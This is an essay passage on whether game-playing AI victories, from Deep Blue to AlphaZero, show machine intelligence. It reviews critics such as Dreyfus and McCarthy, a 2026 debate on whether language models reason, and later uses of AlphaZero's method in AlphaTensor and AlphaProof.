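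$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.04}{0.22} \approx 0.18$$

This person has changed their opinion of chess as a test of intelligence, but not what they mean by intelligence. Similarly, a bank stops relying on a watermark once forgers learn to copy it, but its idea of a genuine banknote stays the same. Shannon's dilemma leaves out the option of keeping our concept of thinking and concluding that skilful chess requires less thinking than we supposed.

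Some critics unfairly find a new reason to deny that machines are intelligent each time one succeeds. But even if all critics did this, it would not follow that Deep Blue had general intelligence, because biased critics can still reach the right conclusion.

### Objections that came before the success

A critic who objects to a test before any machine passes it cannot have invented the objection to explain the result away. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, was the best-known early critic of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that a good chess player, unlike a program, can zero in on the part of the board that matters instead of counting through the possibilities. He also mocked a program that had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Two years later, Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus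 at chess. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time.

Dreyfus was largely right about how strong players think, as de Groot's work on masters suggests. But he seems to have shared Simon's assumption that a strong program would have to play the same way. Simon expected programs to learn to play like that, and Dreyfus doubted that they could. Both were surprised when programs became strong through brute-force calculation instead.

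Dreyfus's broader objection has lasted better. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he classed chess and Go as complex formal problems and separated them from tasks such as understanding ordinary language, where no set of rules determines what is relevant. He drew this distinction 25 years before Deep Blue won, so it was not a reaction to that win.

That distinction also left him open to refutation, and language models now handle ordinary language very well. His defenders can say that he was attacking programs made of explicit rules, whereas language models learn from examples. This is a reasonable defence of his case against rule-based programs, but a weaker one of his view that intelligence depends on having a body, unless one denies that the models understand anything they read.

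The timing of an objection is an imperfect guide to whether it is fair, though. An early objection can still be a bad one. And nobody complained that Go programs misjudge rings of stones until researchers found the weakness, but the complaint is fair.

### McCarthy's complaint about chess as a sport

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" and wanted machines to think, but in a draft paper (McCarthy, 1989) he complained that chess programmers had seldom pursued scientific aims and that their field had become more like a sport and a business. The chess computer Deep Thought had recently beaten its first grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation as its opponent.

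McCarthy (1997) returned to the subject in *AI as Sport*, just after Kasparov's defeat. He recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy thought chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for races, which would have produced a little science but mostly very fast flies.

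McCarthy named three features of human play that programs would need for harder problems:

- People select a few promising moves to examine. Early programs did too, but around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better, because the selection sometimes threw out good ones.
- People notice when a move resembles one that has already failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
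- People divide the board into parts, study each part somewhat separately and then consider how they interact.

To illustrate the last of these, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that existing programs could not search deeply. Some arithmetic suggests that the claim about programs is too strong, although they would lose serious depth. Suppose the wide board offers 160 moves per turn instead of 40. If a program with perfect alpha-beta pruning can search 12 moves ahead on the normal board, the same work would take it nearly 9 moves ahead on the wide one.

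McCarthy said he would instead like to see tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines. He believed champion-level chess was possible with vastly less computation than Deep Blue used. Programs on phones have since proved him right about chess, though their success is partly due to faster chips.

Later programs also had some of what McCarthy found missing. AlphaZero's search concentrates on promising moves, the first feature he missed. But he had also written that dividing the board into parts was absolutely necessary in Go, and AlphaGo won without being programmed to divide it, although its network may have learned something similar. After AlphaZero, Kasparov argued that chess was still useful as a "laboratory of cognition" even though people could no longer compete with machines. That description fits AlphaZero, whose internal concepts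 researchers have studied, better than the tournament programs McCarthy had in mind.

### Standards that people would also fail

An objection is suspicious if people fail the same standard and the critic still calls them intelligent. This was the central issue in a dispute in autumn 2026. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that language models do not reason. His example was AlphaGo's 37th move, which the network that imitated human players would almost never have produced. AlphaGo found it only by searching through possible continuations. Graepel thinks language models have the network's intuition without the search. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises his three main complaints: a language model keeps no explicit record of its beliefs that can be inspected, its knowledge is not separate from its reasoning, and it often makes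 up explanations after reaching an answer.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all three are true of people, and asked whether, by this standard, he himself could reason. Graepel answered that people reason badly on their own, better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud then suggested that language models might only need similar tools.

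Duvenaud seems to have won this exchange, because if made-up explanations show that a model isn't reasoning, they show the same about people. There is decent evidence for the complaint about models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work by Weiyan Shi and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's written reasoning barely affected its performance. But people do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, strongly preferred the pair on the far right, and explained their choice by its quality.

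Graepel's concern about trust is easier to defend. He says that in medicine or engineering we need to find the step where a conclusion went wrong. This can be a good reason to want a different kind of system, however we define reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, he has founded a company to build such systems, so he also has a financial interest in the question.

### Results that would count

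Critics can also guard against the charge by saying in advance what would change their minds. When someone online dismissed his essay, Graepel asked whether language models were reliable in areas where nobody can check the answer, and whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories. These tests are vague, but a machine could pass them. The famous proofs of 2026 don't quite pass, because a computer can check a proof.

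Hassabis considers AlphaGo's 37th move a glimpse of creativity, but says true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it. Chollet's foundation has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. It has replaced its puzzles and games as models mastered them. It published each new test while models were still failing it, though replacing the tests may look like changing the standard whenever a machine succeeds.

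By contrast, a new demand that appears only after a defeat deserves some suspicion. A 1997 workshop on Deep Blue's significance included papers called "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", according to the contents list of AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997). Asking for a tougher game can be fair, but it becomes unfair if the critic won't say what winning it would show.

Some critics, such as Searle, cannot name any result that would persuade them, because they think behaviour never settles the matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects in a similar spirit to the argument in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence. He traces that argument to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. These critics have not changed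 their standard, since no chess result would ever have satisfied them. But for the same reason, their objection cannot help anyone decide how much a victory shows about what a machine can do.

Enthusiasts can change their standards too. A company might present one victory as a milestone toward general intelligence without mentioning the tests its system failed. McCarthy suspected that large companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

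### What the game programs contributed

Shannon hoped that work on a chess machine, which he did not expect to be useful in itself, would act as a "wedge" for more important problems, including translation, routing telephone calls, orchestrating a melody and logical deduction. For decades there was little sign that it did. Schaul and colleagues recalled in 2011 that researchers used to expect techniques from chess to be useful for real-world problems, and said that this had not happened.

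That was fair to say of Deep Blue, but AlphaZero's method has had more uses. AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind program, applied it to matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that neural networks perform constantly. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 tables takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4×4 tables in 49 multiplications instead of 64.

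AlphaTensor treats the search for such shortcuts as a game for one player. A three-dimensional array of numbers, $T_0$, records which products the answer requires. On each move $k$, the player chooses three lists of numbers, $u_k$, $v_k$ and $w_k$, which together describe one multiplication, and subtracts their combined product:

$$T_k = T_{k-1} - u_k \otimes v_k \otimes w_k$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry in one list by every entry in the others. The game ends when only zeros remain, and the number of moves equals the number of multiplications. AlphaTensor found a 47-move solution for 4×4 tables, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

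AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, approaches mathematical proof in much the same way. A language model suggests the next step, a search explores where different steps lead, and the proof checker Lean verifies the result. The program then learns from the proofs it finds. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

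Reasoning models have a looser connection to the game programs. Their developers give them problems with checkable answers and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning that leads to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried a search like AlphaZero's but gave it up, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can.

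| | AlphaZero | AlphaTensor | AlphaProof | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Position on the board | Numbers left in the array | What remains to prove | Question and text so far |
| Move | Legal move | One multiplication | One step of a proof | Next token |
| Source of the reward | Result of the game | Number of moves needed to reach zero | Lean accepts the proof | Answer is correct or code passes its tests |
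| Tree search in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often none |

Reasoning models therefore learn from checked attempts, as AlphaZero did, but this practice did not begin with AlphaGo. Schaul and colleagues say that Arthur Samuel's checkers program may have used the first reinforcement learning algorithm. Dean, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning at Cornell University, points out that AlphaGo combined existing methods. Its type of neural network had already succeeded at recognising images, and earlier Go programs had used the same kind of search. Researchers used games to develop and combine these ideas, but some of the ideas came from elsewhere.

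Hassabis runs the company that built AlphaGo, so he has reason to credit it with as much as possible. He and Dean agree about AlphaProof, but he also says that AlphaGo's approach carried over to AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs, and presents AlphaFold as a result of the Go victory. Dean thinks neither system inherited its ideas from AlphaGo. She seems to be right about AlphaFold at least, because it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined, with no self-play or search through moves. The victory may still have given DeepMind the confidence to start the project.

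The practical gains Dean describes are useful but mostly modest. MuZero's method improved one part of YouTube's video compression and the allocation of memory on computer chips by about 4% each. More specialised versions of AlphaGo's method improved tasks such as sorting data and laying out chips by 5 to 30%, although other researchers have disputed the chip layout results.

These later uses are good evidence that AlphaZero's method is general, but we can learn very little from them about the network that won at chess. Similarly, the first practical steam engines pumped water out of mines, and later ones drove ships across the Atlantic. The ships showed how much people could do with steam, but they didn't show that the earlier mine engines could have powered a ship.
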